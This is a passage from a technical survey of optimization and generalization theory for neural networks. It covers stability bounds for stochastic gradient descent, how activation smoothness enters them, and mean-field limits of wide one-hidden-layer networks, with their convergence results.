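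How far the weights move depends on how the output is scaled. In the network with one hidden layer, dividing the sum by m instead of √m gives each unit so little influence on the output that a typical weight must move by about 1 to change the prediction by 1, however wide the network is. The weights then move by about their starting size, and the Gram matrix no longer stays close to its initial value. Proofs for this scaling, and for residual networks whose weights move, have to compare whole trajectories, so their bounds again include Grönwall's exponential factor in training time.

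## Two training runs that differ in one example

The theorems so far concern only the loss on the training examples. We can also bound the loss on unseen examples by comparing two training trajectories. We train the same network twice from the same starting weights, on two data sets that differ in one example, and ask how far apart the two sets of weights drift. If no single example changes the result much, the network cannot depend heavily on memorising individual examples.

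Bousquet and Elisseeff defined uniform stability in 2002. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets that differ in one example and any example z, the expected losses of the two trained networks on z differ by at most ε. The expectation is over the random choices made during training.

Uniform stability limits the expected gap between training loss and test loss to ε. The proof compares a network trained on z₁, …, zₙ with one trained on z₁′, z₂, …, zₙ, where z₁′ is a fresh example from the same source. The test loss is the first network's expected loss on z₁′. The training loss is its expected loss on an example it trained on, such as z₁. Because z₁ and z₁′ come from the same source, swapping them does not change the expectation, so the training loss also equals the second network's expected loss on z₁′. The gap is therefore the expected difference between the two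 networks' losses on z₁′, which uniform stability limits to ε because their training sets differ in one example.

### How far the runs drift

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds how far the two runs drift apart under stochastic gradient descent, which here computes each step from one random example. Suppose the gradient of the loss on any single example has length at most G and Lipschitz constant β. Let E(k) be the distance between the two runs after k steps, when both draw examples in the same order.

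With probability 1 − 1/n, the next example is one the data sets share. The two runs then apply the same update rule at different points, which multiplies their distance by at most 1 + ηβ. With probability 1/n, the next example is the one that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. On average,

E(k+1) ≤ (1 + ηβ)E(k) + 2ηG/n.

This is the recurrence behind Grönwall's inequality, with 2G/n as the error per unit of training time. A distance E between the weights changes the loss on any example by at most G·E, so

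gap between training and test loss ≤ (2G²/(βn))·(e^(βT) − 1).

With 50,000 examples, G = 1, β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound passes 1 and becomes useless after about 1,000 steps, a fiftieth of one pass through the data. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, a gradient step with η ≤ 2/β never increases the distance between two runs. The distance then grows only through the additions of 2ηG/n, and the bound becomes 2G²T/n, where T is the sum of the step sizes. This bound is 0.02 after a full pass.

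For losses that are not convex, Hardt and colleagues let the step size decay as η_k = c/k. The training time after K steps is then only about c·ln K, which turns the exponential into a power of K:

e^(βc·ln K) = K^(βc).

They also use the fact that stochastic gradient descent usually takes many steps before it first draws the differing example. The probability of drawing it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the two runs are identical. If it appears later, the drift starts from zero at a time when the steps are already short. For a loss between 0 and 1, these two cases give

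gap ≤ t₀/n + (2G²/(β(n − 1)))·(K/t₀)^(βc).

With the best choice of t₀, the bound grows like K^(βc/(βc+1))/n. In the example with c = 1, t₀ is about 3,200 and the bound is 0.13 after 100 passes through the data. With c = 10, the bound exceeds 1 after about two passes.

Step sizes of c/k allow very little training. With c = 1, the step sizes over those 100 passes sum to about 16, a total that a fixed step size of 0.01 reaches in 1,600 steps. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that practitioners rarely use step sizes of order 1/k for this reason. In their experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, step sizes of order 1/√k gave faster training and better accuracy.

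They also prove a stability bound that permits the slower decay. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^H for a fixed H. The sign of the output decides the class, so the class depends only on the direction of the weight vector W. When H = 3, a step of size η changes that direction as much as a step of size η‖W‖ would if W were rescaled to length 1. The loss in their main theorem is zero for a correctly classified example and otherwise equals the absolute value of the output, so training shrinks the weights. With η of order 1/√k, ‖W‖ also falls like 1/√k, so the effective step size η‖W‖ falls like 1/k.

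The argument covers ReLU because it needs only an approximate form of smoothness. But it also requires the training loss on the sphere to stay above half of the lowest achievable test loss. Ma and colleagues motivate this assumption with noisy labels, but it excludes networks that fit such labels perfectly.

### What the activation contributes to G and β

Suppose the labels y are 1 and −1 and the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf)), whose slope in f never exceeds 1 and whose second derivative never exceeds 1/4. Then G is at most the largest length of ∇f, and β is at most

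‖∇f‖²/4 + ‖∇²f‖,

where ∇²f is the Hessian of f.

G and β are easy to bound for the network with one hidden layer and an output scaled by 1/√m. Suppose the output weights are fixed at ±1, the inputs have length at most 1, and wᵣ is the vector of input weights of unit r. The gradient with respect to wᵣ has length at most C/√m, where C is the Lipschitz constant of σ, so ‖∇f‖ ≤ C over all m units. Each second derivative involves only one unit, so ‖∇²f‖ ≤ D/√m, where D bounds |σ″|. For tanh, G is therefore at most 1 and β at most 0.25 + 0.77/√m, so the values in the example were larger than necessary.

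With ReLU, the loss has no finite smoothness constant β. Two runs with nearly identical weights can lie on opposite sides of a kink, and then even a shared example gives them gradients that differ by a fixed amount. The resulting drift does not shrink as the runs get closer and has no factor of 1/n, so the recursion no longer gives a useful bound.

The calculation for one hidden layer does not use a bound on σ. A bound |σ| ≤ B helps when the output weights also train. The gradient of the network's output with respect to those weights has entries σ(wᵣ·x)/√m, so its length is at most B however large the wᵣ become. Boundedness also helps with decaying step sizes, because the term t₀/n is multiplied by the largest possible loss when losses can exceed 1. With fixed output weights, a bounded σ keeps that loss finite for all hidden weights.

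In deep networks, G and β contain the products over layers. For the ten-layer tanh network with squared error, β was at least 3.5 × 10⁹, so keeping βc at 1 would require c ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay at rate μ replaces β with β − μ and that clipping the gradients lowers G, but neither offsets a β that large.

### Only downward curvature separates the runs

The bound 1 + ηβ is looser than necessary for wide networks. When η ≤ 2/β, a gradient step moves two runs apart only where the loss curves downwards, as in the hilltop example. If the downward curvature is at most ν in every direction, the step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ην.

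In the formula for β, the term with ‖∇f‖² comes from a matrix that never curves downwards. All the downward curvature comes from ∇²f, so ν ≤ D/√m for the network with one hidden layer. The exponential factor falls from e^(βT) to

e^(DT/√m).

For tanh and a training time of 500, the exponent is about 1 at a width of 150,000. The bound on the gap after one pass is then about 0.034, compared with 0.02 for a convex loss. A bound on σ″ makes the training problem of a wide network nearly convex, and increasing the width brings it closer to convex.

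*Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021), by Richards and Kuzborskij, uses this near-convexity to analyse gradient descent with squared error, where the size of the prediction error multiplies D/√m. The bound on ∇²f holds for all weights, so the argument does not need a Gram matrix with a positive smallest eigenvalue. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) also covers stochastic gradient descent. According to *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, this line of work brings the test loss of shallow smooth networks to within order 1/√n of the best possible.

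### Deep networks and the shrinking training loss

With more layers, the available bound on ∇²f is of order R^(3L)/√m, which Liu, Zhu and Belkin proved for weights within a distance R of a random start. In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024) combine this bound with a property of the logistic loss. They assume that σ(0) = 0 and that σ and σ′ both have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Tanh meets these conditions, and so does softplus after subtracting ln 2.

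The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. Downward curvature is the product of that slope and the curvature of f, so it is at most the training loss times a bound H on ‖∇²f‖. As the network learns to classify the examples, the loss shrinks and the runs separate more slowly. The distance grows per step by a factor of at most

1 + (4/3)·ηH·(ℒ + ℒ′),

where ℒ and ℒ′ are the current training losses of the two runs. The factor 4/3 allows for a higher loss between the two runs than at either of them.

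The exponent is now H times the sum of η·ℒ over the steps instead of β times the training time. If the loss falls like 1/k and η = 0.01, that sum is about 0.14 after a million steps, while the training time is 10,000. Taheri and colleagues prove that the sum stays bounded by a multiple of ρ², where ρ is the distance from the starting weights to some weights W* with a very small training loss. They then choose a width large enough to keep the exponent at or below 0.05, so the product over all steps is less than 1.1.

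What remains is the sum of the individual disturbances. Their proof leaves one example out instead of replacing it, and the missing example disturbs each step by at most a multiple of its own loss divided by n. These contributions shrink during training too. The result is

gap ≤ 9ρ²(G₀ + 1/4)²/n,

where G₀ bounds the length of ∇f at the random start.

To turn ρ into a rate, they assume that the gradients at the start already separate the two classes. Some direction u of length 1 must satisfy y·∇f(x)·u ≥ γ for every training example, so moving the weights a distance r along u raises every yf by about γr. A distance proportional to 1/γ, up to logarithms, is then enough for a very small loss. After K steps the expected test loss is, again up to logarithms, at most of order

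e^(O(L))/(γ²n) + 1/(γ²K).

The factor e^(O(L)) comes from G₀, which the proof bounds by √(L+1)·c₀^L, where c₀ is the most that one scaled random matrix can stretch a vector, about 2. Squaring this bound gives (L+1)·4^L, which is 48 for two hidden layers and about 11.5 million for ten. The bound has no factor that grows with width, whereas an earlier bound for deep ReLU networks contained √(m/n), which made it useless when the width m exceeded the number of examples n.

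The theorem requires a minimum width of order (6ρ)^(6L+4), with another constant that depends exponentially on depth. Since ρ grows only logarithmically with n, Taheri and colleagues describe this width as polylogarithmic in n. But the exponent is so large that with two hidden layers and ρ = 1, the term 4·(6ρ)^(6L+4) alone is about 10¹³.

One version of the bound contains only measured training losses and equals 2.2/n times their sum over all steps. It closely followed the measured gap for a softplus network with two hidden layers of 500 units, trained to separate two classes of Fashion-MNIST clothing images. That is a good result for a theoretical bound, although the width condition could not be checked and the expected values were estimated from single runs.

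Noisy labels weaken the argument because the best achievable loss is then positive, so the sum of the losses keeps growing. Taheri and colleagues handle this case by stopping training after √n steps, and the test loss still comes within order 1/√n of the best possible. However, their result requires a width of order n^(3L+3), which is of order 10²⁷ for two hidden layers and 1,000 examples.

### Whether the factor e^(O(L)) is necessary

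The exponential can be avoided, at least for ReLU networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves a test loss bound of order L⁶/(γ²n), up to logarithms, under the same kind of separation condition. The required width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, so its power of 1/γ does not grow with depth.

They bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that training can reach, which measures how well those networks could fit random labels, instead of using stability. Like Allen-Zhu and colleagues, they bound products of layer matrices as a whole. This suggests that the e^(O(L)) in the smooth theorem also comes from multiplying bounds for individual layers, but nobody has yet extended the improvement to the stability proof. Up to about seven layers, L⁶ is no smaller than (L+1)·4^L, so only deeper networks benefit.

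*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* gives another way to avoid an exponential in training time. The theorem assumes that σ, σ′ and σ″ are all bounded and compares the deep network with gradient descent on its infinite-width kernel, a convex problem. The average squared difference between their predictions is at most of order

c_σ^L·d·T⁴/m,

where d is the input dimension and c_σ depends only on σ. The growth in training time is therefore polynomial. If the target function lies in the kernel's function space, a width of order c_σ^L·d·n^(5/2) brings the test loss to within c_σ^L/√n of the best possible, up to logarithms. Stronger assumptions on the target and the kernel improve the power of n, but the exponential in depth remains.

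*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies how much the smallest-norm weights that fit the data change when the data changes, without analysing the training trajectory. Gradient flow on homogeneous ReLU networks tends towards such weights, so the question concerns the end of training.

### Decaying step sizes and the slope of the trained network

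Short steps also limit how steeply the trained function can change with its input. *Step by Step* (Sung, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) bounds the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input throughout training, assuming only a differentiable Lipschitz activation and a standard initialization with independent random weights.

A decreasing schedule g(k) limits the step size of each weight matrix so that step k moves the matrix by at most a multiple of g(k)/n. If the values g(k) have a finite sum, the matrix can move only a finite distance, however long training lasts. Its norm is then at most its random starting norm plus that distance. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of all the matrix norms and the Lipschitz constants of the activations between them.

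For one hidden layer of m units, a 1-Lipschitz activation and a schedule that decays like e^(−rk), the largest Lipschitz constant over the first K steps is at most of order

(√m + (2 − e^(−rK))/(rn))²,

with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−m). The limit does not grow with training time beyond the bounded second term. For deeper networks the same proof gives one factor per layer, so the bound is exponential in depth.

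The schedule can also keep g constant for the first τ steps and decay it only afterwards. The bound then contains a term proportional to τ/n. With 100 examples, 100 units, one input, τ = 500, r = 0.03 and the free constants set to 1, the constant phase and the decay together add about 11 to a starting term of at least 20. The resulting bound is at least 940, most of which comes from the random start.

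Sung and colleagues combine this with a convergence guarantee that requires σ, σ′ and σ″ to be bounded. Training uses squared error, but the guarantee concerns the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. The smallest gradient over K steps is at most of order 1/√K, the usual rate for a smooth loss. The two guarantees conflict because the 1/√K rate requires a training time that keeps growing, while a decaying schedule caps it. The theorem resolves this by taking large enough constants in the step-size limits, but these also increase the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

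The bound on the Lipschitz constant also limits the gap between training and test loss. This limit shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For ten-dimensional inputs, a million examples reduce that factor only to about 0.25.

In the experiments, tanh networks learned simple functions from noisy samples, in most cases with the step size starting to decay halfway through 1,000 passes over the data. Networks trained with a constant step size reached similar accuracy and similar Lipschitz constants, so the decay was evidently not what kept the slopes moderate on problems this small. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary gradient descent may already favour functions without steep slopes.

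## Wide networks with one hidden layer compared with their infinite-width limit

Two training runs can also differ in width. If a network with m units trains almost like one with infinitely many, theorems about the infinite network apply to the finite one. This section considers networks whose output is an average over the units, a scaling under which the weights move far from their initial values. The infinite-width limit of such a network is called the mean-field limit.

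### Units as particles

The network has one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x))/m,

where wᵢ holds the input weights of unit i and aᵢ is its output weight. Swapping two units leaves f unchanged, so f depends only on the distribution of the m points (aᵢ, wᵢ). In the mean-field limit a continuous distribution ρ replaces these points, and training moves ρ. (With several hidden layers, one distribution of this kind is no longer enough.)

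To see how ρ moves, fix every aᵢ at 1 and let the loss be the squared error. The gradient with respect to wᵢ contains a factor 1/m, so the step size must include a factor m if the units are to move at a speed that does not depend on the width. Up to a factor of 2, unit i then has the velocity

E[(y − f(x))·σ′(wᵢ·x)x],

where E is the average over examples. The other units affect this velocity only through f(x), which is an average over all of them. In a wide network no single unit changes that average much, so each unit moves like a particle in a field that all the particles create together.

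Writing out f splits the velocity into an attraction and a repulsion. Let

V(w) = −E[yσ(w·x)] and U(w, w′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w′·x)].

The velocity v at w is −∇V(w) minus the average of ∇U(w, w′) over all units w′, with the gradient taken in w. The term with V moves a unit towards weights whose output correlates with the labels, and the term with U pushes it away from units with a similar output. The limit equation

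∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρv)

means that the distribution flows along v without gaining or losing mass.

### Conditions on σ and on its averages

*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) bounds the gap between the loss of a network with m units and the loss of its infinite-width limit. The proof assumes that σ and the labels are bounded and that the output weights start within a fixed bound. For random inputs, the gradient of σ(w·x) with respect to w must have tails about as light as those of a normal distribution, and the step size may change only gradually during training. The smoothness condition applies to V and U, whose gradients must be bounded and Lipschitz.

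Because V and U average over the inputs, σ need not be smooth. The running example is a truncated ReLU, which is linear between two thresholds and constant outside them. Its slope jumps at both thresholds, but a small change in w moves only a small share of normally distributed inputs across a threshold, so the average slope changes only a little. If the data are a fixed finite set, the averages still have jumps, and σ′ must be Lipschitz.

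For smooth activations a short calculation gives the rate at which two networks can drift apart. Let B, C and D again bound σ, σ′ and σ″, and suppose that inputs have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. Match the units of the two networks in pairs, and let no pair be more than Δ apart. The slopes σ′ differ by at most DΔ, and they multiply a prediction error of at most 1 + B. The predictions differ by at most CΔ, and they multiply a slope of at most C. The velocities of matched units therefore differ by at most cΔ, with

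c = (1 + B)D + C².

This gives c ≈ 2.5 for tanh and c ≈ 0.25 for the sigmoid. The constant c depends on the bound B because B limits the prediction error. Without this bound, the error and therefore c could grow with the weights.

### From the limit equation to stochastic gradient descent

Mei and colleagues insert three intermediate systems between the limit equation and stochastic gradient descent. All three start from the same m units, drawn independently from the initial distribution ρ.

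The proof compares the limit equation with m independent particles, each moving in the field of the infinite network. The particles do not influence one another, so at any time they are still an independent sample from ρ, and their loss differs from the limit's only by sampling error. Because σ is bounded, moving one of the m units changes the loss by at most a constant divided by m. McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the fluctuations of such functions, then gives an error of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, with no exponential factor.

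In the system of interacting particles, the m units move in the field they create themselves, which is gradient flow on the finite network. Let Δ(t) now be the largest distance between an interacting particle and its independent counterpart. The field of m units differs from the field of the infinite network by a sampling error δ of order √(log m/m), where the logarithm appears because the bound must hold for all units at once. So

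dΔ/dt ≤ cΔ + δ,

and Grönwall's inequality gives a gap of order e^(cT)/√m. An average of m independent vectors of bounded length has an error of order 1/√m in any dimension, so this bound does not contain the input dimension d. An earlier bound, which Mei, Montanari and Nguyen proved in 2018, required a width much larger than d.

Gradient descent replaces the continuous curves with steps of size η, which adds an error of order e^(cT)·η. Stochastic gradient descent then computes each step from one new example. The resulting noise has mean zero, so over T/η steps it adds up like a random walk, to about η·√(T/η) = √(Tη). It acts on about d weights per unit, which contributes a factor √d. In total, with high probability and at every step up to time T, the two losses differ by at most a constant times

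e^(cT)·(√(log m/m) + √((d + log m)·η)).

The width can therefore stay fixed as d grows, but the step size must shrink like 1/d. Mei and colleagues apply this to telling apart two normal distributions with the same mean and different covariances. The limit comes close to the lowest possible loss in a time independent of d when it starts from suitable distributions. So a fixed number of units is enough, with a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the 2018 version of the theorem also needed the number of units to be proportional to d.

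### Training the output weights

When the output weights also train, unit i contributes aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), which is unbounded even if σ is bounded. The proof must first show that the output weights cannot grow quickly. The velocity of aᵢ is

E[(y − f(x))·σ(wᵢ·x)],

which is at most B times the square root of the loss, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so |aᵢ| is at most a constant times 1 + t.

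The interaction between two units contains the product of their output weights, so the Lipschitz constant of the field is now of order (1 + T)². Grönwall's inequality multiplies it by T, and the bound becomes

e^(cT³)/√m,

again up to logarithms.

With a finite step size η, the loss can rise, so the bound on aᵢ does not apply directly to gradient descent. Mei and colleagues therefore follow gradient descent only until its gap from the gradient flow reaches 1. Until then, its output weights are within 1 of the flow's, so the same Lipschitz constant applies. If η is below a constant times e^(−cT³)/(d + log m), the gap stays at most 1/2 during this period, so it never reaches 1 before time T.

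The table shows the width needed to reduce each bound's width term to 0.1, with c and the leading constant set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Training time | Fixed output weights | Trained output weights |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 2.2 million | 4 × 10¹¹⁰ |
| T = 10 | 49 billion | 4 × 10⁸⁷⁰ |

The entry of 2.2 million assumes c = 1. For tanh, c is 2.5, which raises the entry to about 10¹³. With fixed output weights, T = 5 and d = 100, the step size must also be about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to bring the step-size term down to 0.1. Training then takes about a billion steps, each with a new example.

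The power T³ may be pessimistic. Along gradient flow, the average squared speed of the units, integrated over time, is at most a constant times the initial loss, so a typical unit moves a distance of at most order √T. The proof uses the weaker bound of order T because it tracks the largest gap, which could belong to a unit that moves farther than is typical.

The bound on σ keeps the exponent polynomial in T. If σ grew linearly, the velocity of aᵢ could be proportional to the length of wᵢ, and the velocity of wᵢ could be proportional to |aᵢ|. Both aᵢ and wᵢ could then grow exponentially in time, and the same argument would give an exponent that is exponential in T.

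### Adding noise

Mei and colleagues also treat a version of stochastic gradient descent that adds a small normally distributed random change to every weight at each step. With fixed output weights, the width term keeps the form e^(cT)/√m. With trained output weights there is no fixed bound on |aᵢ|, since among m units some will receive unusually large random changes. The proof then gives a factor of

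e^(e^(cT)·√(log m)).

With c = 1, √m equals this factor when the width m is about 7 × 10¹² for T = 1, and when m has about 38,000 digits for T = 5. The bound also depends on d.

Noise can help when it makes a system's current state depend less on its past. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) describes a line of work with bounds that do not grow with T. Those proofs assume a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that the noise drives the distribution towards equilibrium at a definite rate. That rate can be extremely slow, so the exponential tends to reappear in the running time. Noise of strength τ carries a unit over a barrier of height h in a time of order e^(h/τ), which is about 5 × 10⁸ when h/τ is 20.

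### The near-initialization regime inside the mean-field limit

One theory can cover both dividing the output by m and dividing it by √m. Mei and colleagues multiply the mean-field output by a factor α, and α = √m gives the scaling under which weights stay near their initial values. When time is measured so that the speed at which predictions change does not depend on α, the units move at a speed proportional to 1/α. For large α, the Gram matrix (here a function of two inputs, called the kernel) hardly changes, and training is close to training with the kernel fixed at its initial value.

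With fixed output weights, the prediction errors of the two processes differ after time t by at most a constant times d^(3/2)·t²/α. The bound has no exponential factor because the kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so an existing gap between the two processes does not grow by itself. New differences arise only from the change in the kernel, which is of order t/α by time t, and adding these differences up over time gives t²/α.

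### Following the curvature around each unit

Grönwall's inequality uses one Lipschitz constant for all units at all times. Glasgow and colleagues follow each unit separately and show that, for some problems, a network with polynomially many units stays close to the limit for a polynomially long time. In the theory of interacting particles, propagation of chaos, the phrase in their title, means that particles that start out independent remain almost independent, because each responds only to the average of the others.

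In their setting, all output weights are 1 and every wᵢ keeps length 1. The target is itself a network of finitely many teacher units, and the student network trains on n noisy examples. The activation σ need not be bounded or Lipschitz, as long as σ and its first three derivatives have bounded fifth moments for inputs with light tails. Since wᵢ has length 1, wᵢ·x is rarely large, so even a polynomial of degree four qualifies. Fixing the length of the weights controls the size of σ(wᵢ·x), as bounding σ does for Mei and colleagues.

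Let Δᵢ be the difference between unit i of the finite network and its counterpart in the limit. To first order,

dΔᵢ/dt = SᵢΔᵢ − (average over j of HᵢⱼΔⱼ) + error,

where the error is of order d^(3/2)/√m + √d/√n, up to logarithms. The matrix Sᵢ describes how the velocity of unit i changes with its own position. It is minus the curvature of the loss around that unit when all the others stay in place. The matrices Hᵢⱼ describe how the movement of one unit affects another.

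An example with a single teacher direction u shows what the local curvature changes. Let the inputs be normally distributed and let σ be the Hermite polynomial of degree k, a standard polynomial for working with normal inputs. The alignment α = |w·u| of a unit with the teacher starts near 1/√d, and while it is small it follows roughly

dα/dt = α^(k−1).

A small difference in α then grows at the rate (k − 1)·α^(k−2), which equals k − 1 times the rate at which ln α grows. Between time s and time t, the difference therefore grows by a factor of at most

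(α(t)/α(s))^(k−1).

Because α cannot exceed 1, the total growth for a typical unit is at most d^((k−1)/2), however long the unit takes. A unit spends most of its time where α is small and the curvature is weak, and it moves quickly where the curvature is strong. Glasgow and colleagues call this relation self-concordance.

For k = 4 and d = 100, a unit that starts at α = 0.1 takes a time of about 50 to reach α = 1, and a small difference in α grows by a factor of 1,000 over that time. The fastest growth rate is 3, so a bound that uses this rate throughout gives a factor of e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵. Using the largest rate over all units at each moment would help only a little, because the units pass through the steep stretch at different times and the largest rate is high at most moments. For example, a unit that starts at α = 0.2 reaches α = 1 after a time of about 12.

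### Errors that pass from unit to unit

Polynomial error growth in each unit does not rule out exponential growth across the network. Suppose the error of one unit grows by a factor of 1,000 and part of it passes to another unit through their interaction. The second unit then goes through its own period of rapid growth and multiplies the error again. Over a long enough chain of units, the error would grow exponentially, even though no unit amplifies it by more than 1,000.

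Glasgow and colleagues exclude this by requiring that a disturbance in one unit affect the units that have not yet reached a teacher direction by at most order 1/T on average. The condition holds in the example with one teacher because those units point in many different directions, so most pairs interact weakly.

Units that have reached a teacher direction lie close together and interact strongly. There the proof requires local strong convexity. Around each teacher unit the loss must curve upwards, with a strength at least proportional to the square root of the remaining loss, so that nearby trajectories converge. The interaction also helps overall, since it has no negative eigenvalues, but it can raise the average size of the gaps. If a tenth of the units have the same gap and the rest have none, the interaction pushes all units the opposite way. This shrinks the gap of the tenth and opens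 a gap for the other nine tenths. The proof therefore adds to the average gap a second term that falls in such unbalanced cases. The sum Φ satisfies

dΦ/dt ≤ −c₁√ℒ·Φ + (c₂/T)·∫Φ ds + error,

where the integral runs from 0 to t and ℒ is the loss of the limit. Without the first term, Φ could grow by about e^(√(c₂T)) up to time T. For c₂ = 1 and T = 100 that is 22,000, far below e¹⁰⁰ but still more than any polynomial in T allows in the long run. With the first term, the growth is polynomial in T and d.

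The theorem also assumes that the teacher units are symmetric, meaning that for any two of them, some rotation maps one to the other and leaves the problem unchanged. This holds for two teacher units at any angle and for units evenly spaced around a circle.

For a single teacher direction, the training time depends on the lowest degree k* among the Hermite polynomials that make up σ. Glasgow and colleagues prove that if k* is at least 4, σ is even and no Hermite coefficient is negative, then the limit learns the target in a time of order d^((k*−2)/2). A network with d^(13k*) units and d^(11k*) examples stays close to the limit for that long. For k* = 4, the width is d⁵² and the training time is of order d. With all constants set to 1, the Grönwall bound requires about e^(2d) units, which is more than d⁵² only when d exceeds about 125.

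Far smaller networks were enough in the simulations by Glasgow and colleagues. They used widths from 4,096 upwards with d = 32, for which d⁵² is about 10⁷⁸. They approximated the infinite-width limit with a much wider network and started each smaller network with a subset of its units. As the width m increased, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs fell at least as fast as 1/m. The average distance between matched units grew roughly linearly with time.

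The same happened for targets that break the theorem's conditions, including the product of four ±1 inputs, which a softplus network learned. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a target of this kind on which the approximation fails and found none. This suggests several of the conditions are stronger than necessary. But the experiments did not systematically vary the input dimension d, so they do not show that the required width grows only polynomially with d.

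### A case in which the width must be exponential

Fixing the length of the weights prevents a tiny share of the units from producing the whole output. Glasgow and colleagues give a rough calculation for a homogeneous network with free weights and one teacher direction, with k = 4 and d = 10,000. A typical unit starts with alignment 0.01 and takes time about 10,000 to align with the teacher. A share of about e^(−100) of the units starts with alignment 0.1 and takes time only about 100. Once aligned, these units grow exponentially, and after a further time of 100 they are large enough to produce the whole output.

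The infinite network contains such units and learns the target in a time of order 100. A network with a million units almost certainly has none and takes a time of order 10,000. The two agree only if the width is about e¹⁰⁰, so in this example the required width does grow exponentially with the infinite network's training time T. Glasgow and colleagues expect a similar effect when output weights are trained without a bound.

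If σ is bounded, the output weights grow at most linearly in time, so a share p of the units can change the output by at most a constant times p·(1 + t). For p = 10⁻⁶, these units can noticeably change the output only after a time of order a million. With exponential growth at rate 1, a time of about 14 would be enough.

### Reaching a global minimum

The mean-field limit can also show where training ends. The predictions depend linearly on ρ, so a loss that is convex in the predictions is also convex in ρ. Convexity alone does not exclude poor stationary points, because gradient flow moves units and cannot create them at arbitrary places. Chizat and Bach (2018) showed how to exclude these points when the starting distribution covers enough of the weight space. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends their argument to more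 activations and corrects its treatment of bounded ones.

For squared error, define

g(w) = E[(f(x) − y)·σ(w·x)],

the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of a unit with input weights w and output weight 1. Up to a constant factor, each unit then moves according to

da/dt = −g(w) and dw/dt = −a∇g(w).

If the distribution is not a global minimum, g is not zero everywhere. If g is at most −η in some region, the units there with a positive output weight a stay in the region, because their input weights move downhill on g. Their output weights keep growing, so the mean of a² increases without limit, which contradicts convergence to that distribution. Petit and colleagues call such a set of units an escape region. If the starting distribution gives every region a positive share of the units, gradient flow preserves this property, so some units are always in the escape region.

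The flow keeps changing the distribution slightly, so g also changes, and the region must persist despite this. If σ is bounded by B, a small change in f changes g by at most B times as much for every w, so g stays below −η/2 throughout the region. For activations that grow like ReLU, the change in g can grow with the length of w, so the proof has to work with g divided by that length.

A bounded σ makes the proof harder at the edge of the region. For a long weight vector w, tanh(w·x) is almost a step function, whose value depends on the direction of w and hardly on its length. Moving w by a distance of 1 perpendicular to itself turns it by an angle of only about 1/‖w‖, so ∇g can shrink like 1/‖w‖. A tiny change in the distribution might then reverse the direction in which units move at a distant part of the edge and let them leave the region. Petit and colleagues also require that ‖w‖ times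 the change in ∇g tend to zero, uniformly in w, as the change in the distribution tends to zero.

This requirement holds for activations whose slope is integrable and falls faster than 1/|z|, such as sigmoid, tanh and softsign, provided the inputs have a continuous density that falls off faster than ‖x‖^(−(d+2)). A finite training set has no density, so this version of the theorem concerns the loss over the whole data distribution. A different construction handles finite data and also covers GELU, SiLU and softplus. It assumes that g² has a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction, which is hard to check in advance.

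A bounded σ reduces the exponent in the stability bound to T³, but it also slows the escape from a poor stationary point. In the escape region that Petit and colleagues construct for GELU and SiLU, input and output weights reinforce each other and both grow exponentially. With a bounded σ, the output weights grow only linearly.

The general case is open for networks with several outputs and a bounded σ. With one output, the sign of the output weight a determines whether a unit moves down or up on g, but with several outputs a is a vector that can turn during training, so a unit may leave the region where it was lowering the loss.

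All these theorems assume that the flow converges, including its mean squared weight. They do not apply to a run whose weights grow without bound, as can happen with the cross-entropy loss. They also assume that certain functions derived from g behave regularly at some level, a condition that Petit and colleagues consider technical and probably weak.

If the flow converges, the result carries over to finite networks. Petit and colleagues prove that the limit equation depends continuously on its starting distribution over any finite time, provided σ′ is bounded and Lipschitz and the starting weights have light tails. One can therefore choose a time T at which the limit's loss is close to the minimum, and then a width at which the finite network still follows the limit at time T. After that, gradient flow cannot raise the finite network's loss. The theorem does not bound T, so it does not bound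 the width either.

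## Many-layer networks compared with their infinite-width and infinite-depth limits

With one hidden layer, the exponent in Grönwall's inequality grows with the size of the output weights. With several hidden layers, a disturbance passes through several sets of weights, and the exponent contains the product of their sizes, so the available bounds for plain networks are extremely large. In residual networks with L layers and corrections of size 1/L, the product over the layers stays bounded, and the exponent does not grow with depth.

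### Plain networks with several hidden layers

*A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2021) studies plain networks in which every layer after the first averages over the units below it instead of summing over them. It uses larger step sizes to compensate, so the weights in every layer move far from their starting values.

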